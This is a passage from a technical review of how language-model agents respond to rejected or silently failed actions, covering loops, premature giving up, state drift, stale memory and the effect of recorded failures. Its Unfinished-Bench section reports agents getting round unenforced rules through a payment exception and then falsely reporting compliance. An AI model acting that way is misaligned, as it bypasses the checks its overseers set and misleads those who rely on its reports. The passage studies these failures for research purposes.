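In the last test, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models the current position, a list of the legal moves and the previous move. The model replied with a single number, the harness played the corresponding move, and a new prompt followed. A run ended if the model returned to any earlier position or reached 50 moves.

No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini reached the move limit in 68% of its runs. It made nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle on average, but reduced the tiles' total distance from their correct cells by only about six.

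Schepanowski and Ling regard this as evidence of a failure to plan, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. That reading is reasonable, but the test also took away things that help with planning. The model could give only one move per query and couldn't leave itself a note about what it intended to do next. It saw only the last move, although the harness penalised a return to any earlier position. The 50-move limit was also tight, since GPT-5-Thinking's successful solutions in the retry test had averaged 49 moves.

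The length of the loops would help show how much the missing history contributed to them. A player can return to an earlier position in two moves by sliding a tile and then sliding it back. Without such a reversal, the shortest loop takes 12 moves, with the gap going three times around a block of four cells. A model that sees only the previous move can avoid the two-move loop but lacks the record it would need to detect the longer one.

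Llama 3.1 8B's failure in its published run was avoidable. It moved tile 1 and then immediately moved it back, although the prompt included an instruction not to undo the previous move. The prompt's list of valid moves still included tile 1, which conflicted with that instruction. GPT-5-mini evidently avoided undoing its moves in most runs, since it reached 50 moves without repeating a position.

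A full history doesn't necessarily prevent loops. Su and colleagues gave their Tower of Hanoi agents every earlier move, and the agents still got stuck in loops.

### Giving up on solvable problems

Some models stop trying. Schepanowski and Ling call a reply a "graceful failure" when the model refuses to solve the puzzle or asks for clarification. GPT-5-mini did this much more often when its prompt included worked solutions or search examples, even though every prompt stated that the puzzle was solvable. Graceful failures contain no illegal moves. If researchers reported only the illegal rate, a model that gave up on every hard puzzle would seem to follow the rules better than one that attempted them all.

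An agent that can see the result of each action should be better able to decide whether to continue. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 could ask for a list of legal actions, see the new state after each action and return to the start at any time. For comparison, the model also wrote complete plans. If a plan was invalid, the harness discarded it and sent the original prompt again, with no information about the failure.

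With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, the step-by-step agent solved 68 problems and the whole-plan method solved 65. Göbel and colleagues ran each method once, so chance could easily account for a difference of three problems. The step-by-step agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as the whole-plan method.

The replies showed the agent whether an action was legal and whether it had reached the goal, but not whether it was getting closer. Göbel and colleagues think this explains the small gain. A coding agent can run tests that point to a fault in its program, whereas the Blocksworld agent has to judge its own progress. The explanation is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it by adding a measure of progress to the replies.

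The agent stopped early on six problems because it had decided that they were unsolvable. It was wrong about four of them, which the whole-plan method solved. It was almost certainly wrong about the other two, because in Blocksworld an agent can always put every block on the table and build the target stacks from there, though it may not have time to finish.

The whole-plan results also limit what we can conclude from Gumaan's experiment with deleted failures. The whole-plan method took a median of two attempts on the problems it solved, so at least half of those problems needed a retry from a clean prompt. Göbel and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which adds a little randomness to the model's choices, and this was evidently enough for the same prompt to produce a different and better plan. Deleting a failed attempt can therefore work, but the harness needs some other source of variation.

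### Repeated actions on websites and desktops

A mistaken click on a website or in a desktop program often does nothing and produces no error message, so the agent has to notice that the next screenshot looks the same as the last one.

Agents often fail to notice that an action has had no effect, and they repeat it. In 29% of the runs that *BrowserForge* (2026) analysed, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. *StressWeb* (2026) found consecutive identical actions in 58.4% of runs in an unmodified web environment. The share rose above 96% under two kinds of change to the environment, which the paper calls semantic perturbations, and the longest sequence was 92 identical actions.

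Repetition rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a repeat. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested two agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 812 web tasks. They classed 21% of one agent's actions and 19% of the other's as repetitive. In their worked example, two identical clicks in a row count as two repetitive actions. Counting only the second click, which is the actual repeat, would halve the rate in that example. Their harness also stopped a run after more than three repeats of an action on an unchanged page, which limited how high the rate could go.

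The recovery rates that Shahnovsky and Dror report, 36% and 31%, are not comparable with those for illegal moves either, because they count a recovery when an agent returns to the sequence of steps a person took to complete the task. By this definition, an agent that makes a legal detour needs to "recover", and one that finds a different route to the right answer may never do so.

Some repeated actions are also sensible. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found identical tool calls on three or more consecutive turns in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. It treats these as signs that the agent is stuck. But in its example, an agent entered "HEAD NORTH" three times. If the task was a text adventure, as the command suggests, the agent may have been walking through three rooms.

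The definition in *DeLoop* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the same call, the same arguments and the same result. It would count three attempts to walk into a wall, but not three steps north through different rooms. It can still include reasonable behaviour, such as checking several times whether a slow download has finished.

Repetition tends to accompany failure. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports substantially more of it in failed runs than in successful ones. Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, list repeating a wrong action as one of three main types of failure in agents built on a two-billion-parameter model. But agents sometimes succeed despite repeating themselves. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated itself in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and still completed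 14 of those 44. That study counts a step as repetition only if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice.

Telling an agent that it is stuck may not help much. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) studied agents small enough to run on a user's own computer. In one test with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the harness added a written reflection on the problem to the prompt when it detected repetition. The agent still repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. The harness stepped in only when the agent was already repeating itself, so these figures describe the agent's most difficult moments, not its typical response to feedback.

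The agent could usually produce a different action. When Lee and Choi sampled four actions from the same situation, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and all four were identical in only 8.4%. In one example, the agent kept trying to paste from an empty clipboard, although another sampled action was to type the web address directly. Their remedy is to sample several actions, discard any that match the loop and let the model choose among the rest.

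Lee and Choi tested their filter alone only on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose success rate on the desktop benchmark OSWorld rose from 32.8% to 34.8%, averaged over five trials with a limit of 50 steps. The gain is small, but Gumaan's block reduced repetition without increasing the number of tasks solved. The filter may have done better because it excludes variations on the repeated action as well as exact copies, so an agent can't always get around it by adding a few characters to a failed action.

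Sometimes the repeated action is the right response to misleading information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that opened a drop-down menu and then took a screenshot before choosing an option. The screenshot closed the menu, so the agent saw it closed and opened it again, indefinitely. A model that understood the website perfectly could get stuck in the same loop. The programmer can fix this by changing how the software takes screenshots or by adding a check for repeated actions.

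Most of the models named in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger agents must get stuck less often, at least on the same tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, so it could have failed by looping on at most about 17% of the tasks. The Qwen agents in Lee and Choi's tests failed about two-thirds of their tasks.

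On longer tasks, Claude Opus 5 has persisted unproductively in another way. Wang and colleagues built more than 300 tasks, with an average of nine subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. The model occasionally took actions unrelated to any subgoal, sometimes for more than 50 steps, even in runs where it completed every subgoal. A count of exact repeats could miss all of these actions, because they need not be identical.

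Models also have trouble recognising when to stop. Some of the subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that did not exist. Human annotators labelled 15.3% of the cases infeasible. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to judge the same recordings, it labelled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The model was judging other agents' work, so it might behave differently when doing the task itself. An agent that made this error while working would keep trying to do something impossible, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error in Blocksworld and gave up on problems it could have solved.

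## Silent state drift: acting as if a failed move had succeeded

After a rejected move, some agents go on to the next step of their plan as if the move had worked. State drift is the gap between the state an agent acts on and the environment's true state, and it is silent when nothing in the transcript marks it. An agent that repeats the rejected move may still have the position right, since the move hasn't happened.

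Drift can result from ordinary planning. The agent proposes a move, predicts the resulting board and plans its next move from there. A clear refusal gives it a reason to return to the actual board. If the refusal is missing or vague, or the agent overlooks it, the agent keeps planning from the board it predicted.

### One slip in a three-disk game

In this invented example, an agent is moving three disks from peg A to peg C and names two pegs for each move. After the first two moves of the shortest solution, disk 3 is on A, disk 2 is on B and disk 1 is on C. The agent then means to move disk 1 from C to B but writes "B to C". The environment rejects the move with the reply "Nothing happens.", and the agent ignores this reply and all later ones.

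| Turn | Proposal | In the agent's imagined position | On the real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B to C | disk 1 moves from C to B, as intended | illegal: disk 2 would land on disk 1 |
| 4 | A to C | disk 3 moves to an empty peg | illegal: disk 3 would land on disk 1 |
| 5 | B to A | disk 1 moves to an empty peg | legal: disk 2 lands on disk 3 |
| 6 | B to C | disk 2 lands on disk 3 | illegal: peg B is empty |
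| 7 | A to C | disk 1 lands on disk 2 and the puzzle is solved | illegal: disk 2 would land on disk 1 |

The agent stops after turn 7 with two disks still on peg A. Four of its seven proposals were illegal, which is slightly worse than random guessing. But it made only one mistake, in writing down a move, and every later move was legal in the position it assumed.

The only legal move after the slip, on turn 5, undid turn 2 and left the puzzle six moves from the goal instead of five. The environment would have rejected this move if the agent had needed to name the disk.

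### What a count of illegal moves misses

The agent in the example ignored a clear error. In such a case, a count of illegal moves includes the refused proposals, but it doesn't show that drift caused most of them, and it omits the harmful legal move.

A silent no-op can leave even less evidence. If an agent clicks on a part of a web page that doesn't respond, it breaks no rule, and the environment may have nothing to log. If the agent then types a message into the window that stayed open, that action is also valid. The agent can therefore send the message to the wrong person while its illegal-move count stays at zero.

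An unenforced rule causes a different problem, because the environment carries out moves that break it. Suppose the programmer of the Hanoi game forgot to check the size rule, and the agent proposes the same moves. Turn 3 puts disk 2 on disk 1, and turn 4 puts disk 3 on top of both. All three disks are now on peg C, with the largest on top. The remaining moves fail only because pegs A and B are empty. The log contains three rejections, none of them for breaking the size rule, and records the two moves that did break it as successes. A program that checked only whether every disk had reached peg C would count the game as solved.

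The agent is also wrong about the board here, because it assumes the disks are stacked in the proper order. Even an agent that had tracked the moves correctly could make mistakes later if it inferred the order of the disks from the rules.

### When the screen doesn't change

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when their last action has changed nothing. Many of the cases come from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents exchange messages with colleagues played by language models. The researchers ran an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B and used another model, o4-mini, to find the steps where the agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's. They then replaced the screen after the switch with a copy of the screen before it, so the switch appeared to have failed. Each model under test received the same fixed history and had to choose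 the next action.

Missing a failed action can have serious consequences. In one case, an agent had to tell two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, that their passwords were invalid. It tried to open Mark's chat, but the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

A model judge, also o4-mini, scored each response from 0 to 2. A response scored 2 if the agent recognised that its last action had no effect and adapted, 1 if it responded sensibly without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carried on as if the action had worked. In one example that scored 1, the agent sent the same message again with the same reasoning, as if for the first time. Repeating the message may be sensible, because an action on a web page can fail for a temporary reason.

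The table gives results for the 11 models with complete data. The average score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a separate set of cases in which the history contained an explicit error message.

| Model | Average score, unchanged screen | Scored 0, unchanged screen | Scored 0, explicit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.69 | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 26.9% | 32.5% |
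| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.58 | 37.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 39.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 46.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.53 | 46.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 55.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 56.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 56.4% | 37.7% |

Nine of the 11 models received a score of 0 less often when the history contained an explicit error. This suggests that error messages help but does not establish it, because the histories with and without explicit errors come from different tasks.

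Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o have similar averages for different reasons. The scores imply that Gemini adapted without mentioning the failure in about 35% of cases, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o acknowledged the failure more often, but it also scored 0 more often.

The percentages may overstate drift somewhat. Zhang and colleagues also class as hallucinating some agents that noticed the problem but responded badly, for example by filling a file with invented salaries or giving up at once. Such an agent has failed the task, but it hasn't mistaken the failed action for a successful one.

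The judge is another source of error. Its scores matched those of human annotators on 75.6% of 160 responses drawn from the whole benchmark, and on 78.9% of the responses that scored 0. When the researchers reran the judge with some randomness, its scores matched the earlier ones 82–85% of the time. The large gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Llama models is probably real, but gaps of a few points are weak evidence when the judge's scores differ from human scores on about one response in four.

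These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble on a harder version of the problem. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, altered working websites and checked the server's data at the end of each run. One type of alteration made the website confirm an action that had changed nothing on the server. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and finished without checking the order's status.

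Six agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, failed 70% of the runs on websites altered to show false confirmations. They also failed about 44% of all tasks on the unaltered websites, so the false confirmations can't account for the whole 70%. Across all types of alteration, 54–85% of the runs an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. In some of those runs, the agent may simply have left out a step.

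A false confirmation is harder to detect than an unchanged screen because the agent's latest evidence suggests that the action worked. The agent has to look up the order or reload the page to discover that it failed. People handled this better than the six agents did. Their success rate fell by 10 percentage points on altered websites, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents, although people attempted only 140 of the 519 tasks.

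### Rules that the environment doesn't enforce

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break rules that their tools don't enforce. The benchmark has 97 office scenarios in seven invented organisations. In each scenario, the agent can complete the task only by changing something a rule protects, such as a payment that still needs a signature. The correct response is to do part of the work and report the obstacle. A program checks the tools' logs and the final data to see whether the protected item changed.

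Each rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the agent had to read. Each task was run with and without "persistence". In the persistent version, the instructions included an order to finish the job, and the harness sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule was | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
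|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages for 12 open-weight models, and results varied widely between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

Ignorance of the rule explains very few of these violations. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared in the transcript before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had a model examine a sample of 98 such violations, and in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often justified breaking a rule by citing the user's goal.

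One run shows that counting rejections can miss the violation that matters. Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The payment tool blocked the normal route and rejected the agent's attempt to sign as someone else. It accepted the payment when the agent used an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned, a restriction the agent had noted in its reasoning.

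The agents' own reports were unreliable too. In 60 of 178 violations that the model judge examined, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied. For example, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval and then described it as "still a draft". We can't tell from the report alone whether the agent lost track of what it had done or misreported it. Either way, anyone who relies on the report, including another agent that takes over the work, will be wrong about the state.

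Stating a rule still greatly reduces violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks designed to provoke violations. The model made forbidden calls in 98.5% of tasks when its prompt omitted the policy and in 14.8% when the prompt included it. Missing information mostly explains the violations in the first condition, but it can't explain those in the second, where the model was given the policy.

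Enforcement also changes what researchers can count. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a "Hard World", which blocks forbidden calls, with a "Soft World", which executes them. In one set of 100 scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden call in 82% of cases in the Hard World and completed a violation in 41% in the Soft World. Attempts and completed violations are different measures, so the gap doesn't show that the model obeyed the rules better when they weren't enforced.

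### Out-of-date facts in an agent's memory

An agent can also drift without a failed action, by relying on information that was once correct. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines state drift as acting on a stale or incomplete version of the state even when the right information is in the context. For example, an agent might keep recommending $1,000 products after the user has cut the budget from $1,000 to $800.

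They labelled a failure as drift only after ruling out other explanations. The needed fact might have been missing from the context, or the agent might have misunderstood the question, given the right answer in the wrong format, or used the current value but reasoned badly. They dropped failures they couldn't assign to a cause.

In one test, every prompt contained all the facts needed, so failed memory retrieval couldn't explain any mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and model judges attributed 16 of these to drift (44.4% of the failures and about 5% of all questions). On MemoryArena, a benchmark of longer tasks, the judges attributed 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning to drift. Fan and colleagues treat all these rates as upper limits because human annotators found less drift than the judges did.

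Keeping an explicit record of the current state improved accuracy. The StateMem method stores each fact separately, marks it when a later fact replaces it, and flags anything that depended on the old value. On 322 questions about changing facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% correctly with the full conversation in its prompt and 36.3% with StateMem. The share of answers that used the outdated value fell from 64.0% to 49.1%. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 23.3%, but the share of outdated answers barely changed. StateMem's developers built the questions around the kinds of error it is meant to prevent, and they accept that its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

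A simpler version required the model, before answering, to list how each relevant value had changed. This raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory systems. A control prompt of similar length, which only had the model extract relevant information, produced part of this gain, and listing the changes added another 15 to 32 points.

After a rejected action, the agent may act on a new state that never came about, whereas in the memory study it acts on an old state after the world has changed. A remedy for one error can therefore make the other worse. The simpler version of StateMem includes a rule that later information replaces earlier information. If a Hanoi agent applied that rule to its own notes, "disk 1 is now on B" would replace the correct entry even though the environment had refused the move. The agent should update its record only with moves that the environment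 has executed.

### Overriding a state that the model has been given

Supplying the true state doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), models played the part of the environment. Each model received the complete current state, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

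In one case, the call marked a task as completed, and the real tool accepted it because the supplied state listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed". Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unfinished prerequisite, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the task didn't exist.

Another call added three wildlife sightings that passed every check in the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75, which is valid. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on assumptions about how such software usually works. As in the Swap puzzle, imagining extra rules like these would not cause an agent to make illegal moves.

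These are selected examples, but the models also tracked changes badly overall. On the 300 of the benchmark's 400 calls that changed the state, the seven models predicted the new state exactly in only 10–23% of cases. The test is strict, and some required values, such as the exact time of a call, were impossible to predict.

On the 20 calls that failed, all seven models correctly predicted no change to the state. This suggests that models can apply the rule that a refused action has no effect, at least when given the state and the code. But the evidence is weak because the models also often predicted no change when several things should have changed.

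A model can correctly predict a tool's reply and still be wrong about the state after the call. When a call changed three or more values and the model got the new state wrong, four of the models still predicted the reply exactly in at least half the cases. So a reply that matches an agent's expectations doesn't confirm that the agent is right about the rest of the state.

### Measuring drift

The most direct test is to ask the agent for the full state after every action and compare its answer with the environment's record. The first divergence is the first turn on which the two differ. In the Hanoi example, the agent would report the position correctly after turn 2 but wrongly report disk 1 on B after turn 3, so the first divergence is at turn 3.

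The reports also help explain each illegal move. As before, let s be the true state before the move, ŝ the state the agent reported, and L the set of legal moves. If a move is in L(ŝ) but not in L(s), the agent's mistaken view of the position can explain the error. If it is in neither set, the agent broke a rule even in the position it reported, or wrote down a move it didn't intend. In the example, the illegal moves on turns 4, 6 and 7 are in the first group, and the original slip is in the second. Counting the groups separately would attribute three of the four illegal moves to drift, rather than none.

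The chess tests showed that models sometimes update a position wrongly even after a legal move. Researchers therefore need to compare how often the position a model reports differs from the actual one after rejected moves and after executed moves. Only a higher rate after rejected moves would point to the rejection as a cause.

Asking the model to describe the board can itself correct the drift, because the question may lead the model to read the board again, and its answer stays in the transcript as a fresh record. Researchers can avoid this by asking in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original run. However, the model may describe the board more carefully when asked than it reads the board when choosing a move. A second set of games without questions would show how much asking changes play.

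*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates the agent's belief about the state by decoding it, then compares that estimate with the action the agent takes. This separates mistaken beliefs from actions that don't fit the belief. In the test grid, walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, much like a silent no-op. However, the agent receives the full grid on every turn and no record of earlier actions, so it can misread its position but can't carry over a false memory of a failed move. Studying that kind of drift would require putting the history back into the prompt.

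## How accumulated failures affect later decisions, and training against them

A rejected action doesn't change the environment, but the harness usually keeps the attempt and the error message in the prompt for the rest of the episode. An agent that has failed ten times then chooses its next action with all ten failures in its prompt. If these records make further mistakes more likely, some illegal moves late in an episode result from the agent's earlier failures rather than from a poor grasp of the rules.

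### Hard tasks and early finishes

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, in the simulated house ALFWorld, with 20 turns per episode. They examined how its success rate varied with error token density, the share of the history taken up by failed actions and their error messages. The model succeeded in 40.1% of episodes with no error text, 11.7% to 16.7% of episodes with a density above zero but below 40%, and 6.7% of episodes with a density of 40% or more.

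These figures don't show that the error text does harm, because hard tasks produce both more errors and fewer successes. Success also limits the number of errors, since an episode ends as soon as the agent finishes the task, while a stuck agent can keep making errors until its turns run out.

The same problem affects the comparison between models.

| Model in ALFWorld | Episodes with an error | Success with an error | Success without one |
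|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 33.3% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.1% | 27.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 42.9% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.3% | 20.6% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 8.2% | 40.1% |

All five models did worse in episodes with an error, but this doesn't show that the errors caused the worse results. Only 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's episodes were error-free, and those probably had the easiest tasks.

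### Inserting and deleting failures

To separate the effect of the error text from that of the task's difficulty, Wang and colleagues stopped episodes a quarter or half way through and continued each one from several versions of its history. The state of the house and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. They inserted up to three invalid actions with their error messages in one version, inserted the same number of neutral turns of matching length in another, and deleted the most recent one or two failures in a third.

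The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unedited history. The first number in each cell is for edits made a quarter of the way through, and the second is for edits made halfway through.

| Turns inserted or deleted | Failures inserted | Neutral turns inserted | Extra cost of failures | Failures deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 | +2.5 / +2.0 |
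| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 | +20.0 / +13.6 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 | not reported |

Inserted failures lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because each comparison starts from the same point in the same episode. This is good evidence that recorded failures do some harm to this model's performance in ALFWorld.

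But the harm is small compared with the 32-point gap between Qwen3-8B's episodes with and without errors, and it doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures. When the researchers inserted three turns, neutral text caused about two-thirds as much loss as failures did, so most of the loss came from the longer history. Three repeats of the quarter-way test gave similar results, but they used the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

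Deleting two failures helped far more than deleting one, but the two results come from different sets of episodes. Only episodes with at least two failures can have two deleted, and an agent that has already failed twice may well be stuck in a loop, so changing the prompt could help it more. The deleted failures were also the model's own mistakes, which it may be more likely to repeat than those the researchers inserted. Deletion also shortens the prompt, and this experiment did not control for prompt length.

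### Errors without error messages

Mistakes can affect later decisions even when nothing marks them as mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

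The score covered only the latest addition. If the history showed a total of 40 when it should have been 50, and the next number was 7, 47 counted as correct. An earlier error therefore couldn't lower the score directly.

Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors. The earlier Hanoi calculation assumed a constant error rate per move, so if errors make further errors more likely, long solutions fail sooner than it predicts.

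Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and reinforcement learning trains models to complete the task rather than to continue the text in front of them. In the ALFWorld episodes used to measure error density, Qwen3-8B could write at most 256 tokens per turn, which left little room for reasoning. Recorded failures might harm a model's performance less if it reasons at greater length.

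Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in a published set of annotated agent failures, and estimated that 48% of the ALFWorld failures resemble it. This is much weaker evidence than their experiment, because they counted failures that annotators attributed to repeated mistakes, inefficient plans or misjudged progress, and a hard task could cause any of these on its own.

### A model of retries

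Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a mathematical model of an agent that retries a whole task with its failed attempts still in the prompt. The task has T steps, and an attempt fails if any step fails. The error rate per step is e₀ on the first attempt and rises to e₁ on every later one. The chance of success is then p₀ = (1 − e₀)^T on the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − e₁)^T on each retry, and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

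1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1).

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every issue had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the observed 81.2%, each retry would have to succeed just 11.3% of the time. With eight steps per task, the error rate per step would then rise from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, a factor of 7.1.

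Yang calculated the retry rate from the same 81.2% that the formula then reproduces, so the formula had to fit closely, and its fit to within 0.001 doesn't test the theory.

An explanation without contamination fits equally well. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the problems and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

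In Yang's other data, two coding agents that started every attempt afresh also fell far short of the prediction for independent attempts. Within five attempts, USEagent solved 49.5% of its problems instead of the predicted 86.7%, and OpenHands solved 44.1% instead of 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some problems being harder than others, and this could also explain Verdent's result.

Yang also proves that clearing the context before a retry always improves the chance of success. The proof assumes that clearing it returns the error rate to e₀, which is the point in dispute. In an experiment with coding agents in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how the agents failed but did not help them succeed. The success rate went from 5.0% to 0.0%, a difference of at most two runs in a 40-run experiment.

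### Why deleting failures helped in one test and not in another

In Gumaan's test, deleting failed calls raised the rate of exact repeats from 31% to 80%. In ALFWorld, deletion raised the success rate, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Gumaan | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
| Tasks | 24 office tasks, six steps each | ALFWorld, 20 turns each |
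| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy with a small repetition penalty, at least in the unedited episodes |
| What was deleted | Every failed call, as soon as it failed | The most recent one or two failures, once, partway through |
| Main result | More exact repeats; 8 tasks solved instead of 10 | Success up by 2.0 to 20.0 points |

What a harness deletes and when probably matters most. Gumaan's harness deleted each failed call immediately, so under greedy decoding the model kept receiving the same prompt and writing the same call.

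In ALFWorld, some of the deleted failures could be several turns old. Suppose an agent opens a drawer, tries to take a mug that isn't there, and then walks to the table. Deleting the failed attempt leaves a history in which the agent opened the drawer and walked to the table. The model has never answered that prompt before, so it won't necessarily repeat the mistake. If the deleted failure was the latest turn, the agent might repeat it. But the researchers edited the history only once, so the new failure would stay in the history and make the next prompt different.

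Decoding is a less convincing explanation. Random sampling can produce a different action from the same prompt, as it evidently did for the Blocksworld planner, but Wang and colleagues describe greedy decoding for their unedited ALFWorld episodes. A repetition penalty makes words already in the prompt less likely, but it doesn't make the model answer the same prompt differently. The repeated deletion tests used different random seeds and gave slightly different results, so those runs may have involved some randomness.

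Model size could also matter, since a larger model may make better use of a shorter history, but neither experiment tested deletion at more than one size. The studies also measure different things. Gumaan's 80% is a repetition rate, and the test was too small to show an effect on success.

Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer when its prompt contained only the most recent turns. Their task avoids the problem of restored prompts because every turn includes a new word. It is also unusually well suited to deleting old turns, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them.

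A harness can also delete the failed call but leave a note about it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compares removing failed calls with keeping them in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding. In both conditions, the prompt included the same note, which named the failed call, gave the error and advised the model to retry, correct the call or stop.

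On invented tasks, keeping the call led to the right next action slightly more often, by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Two Llama models accounted for nearly all of the difference. For example, when access to a service was forbidden, Llama 3.3 70B should have stopped and told the user. It stopped in 100% of cases when the harness kept the call and put the note in a new message, but in 2% when the harness removed the call and added the note to the user's original request. The position of the note seems to have mattered more than the missing call, because when Woo and colleagues removed the call but put the note in a new message, the models did almost as well as when the call stayed.

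Results from real coding sessions gave some reason to keep the failed call. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases with the call and 45.6% without it. This evidence is fragile because all the cases came from six sessions. Under a stricter scoring rule that rejected responses with extra calls, the benefit shrank to 6.7 points, which could be chance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only other model tested this way, showed no clear difference.

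### When the mistake has changed the world

Deleting a rejected Tower of Hanoi move from the history leaves an accurate account of the board, because the disks never moved. But if the environment doesn't check the size rule and executes an illegal move, such as putting disk 2 on the smaller disk 1, deleting that move leaves no record of why the disks are in the wrong order.

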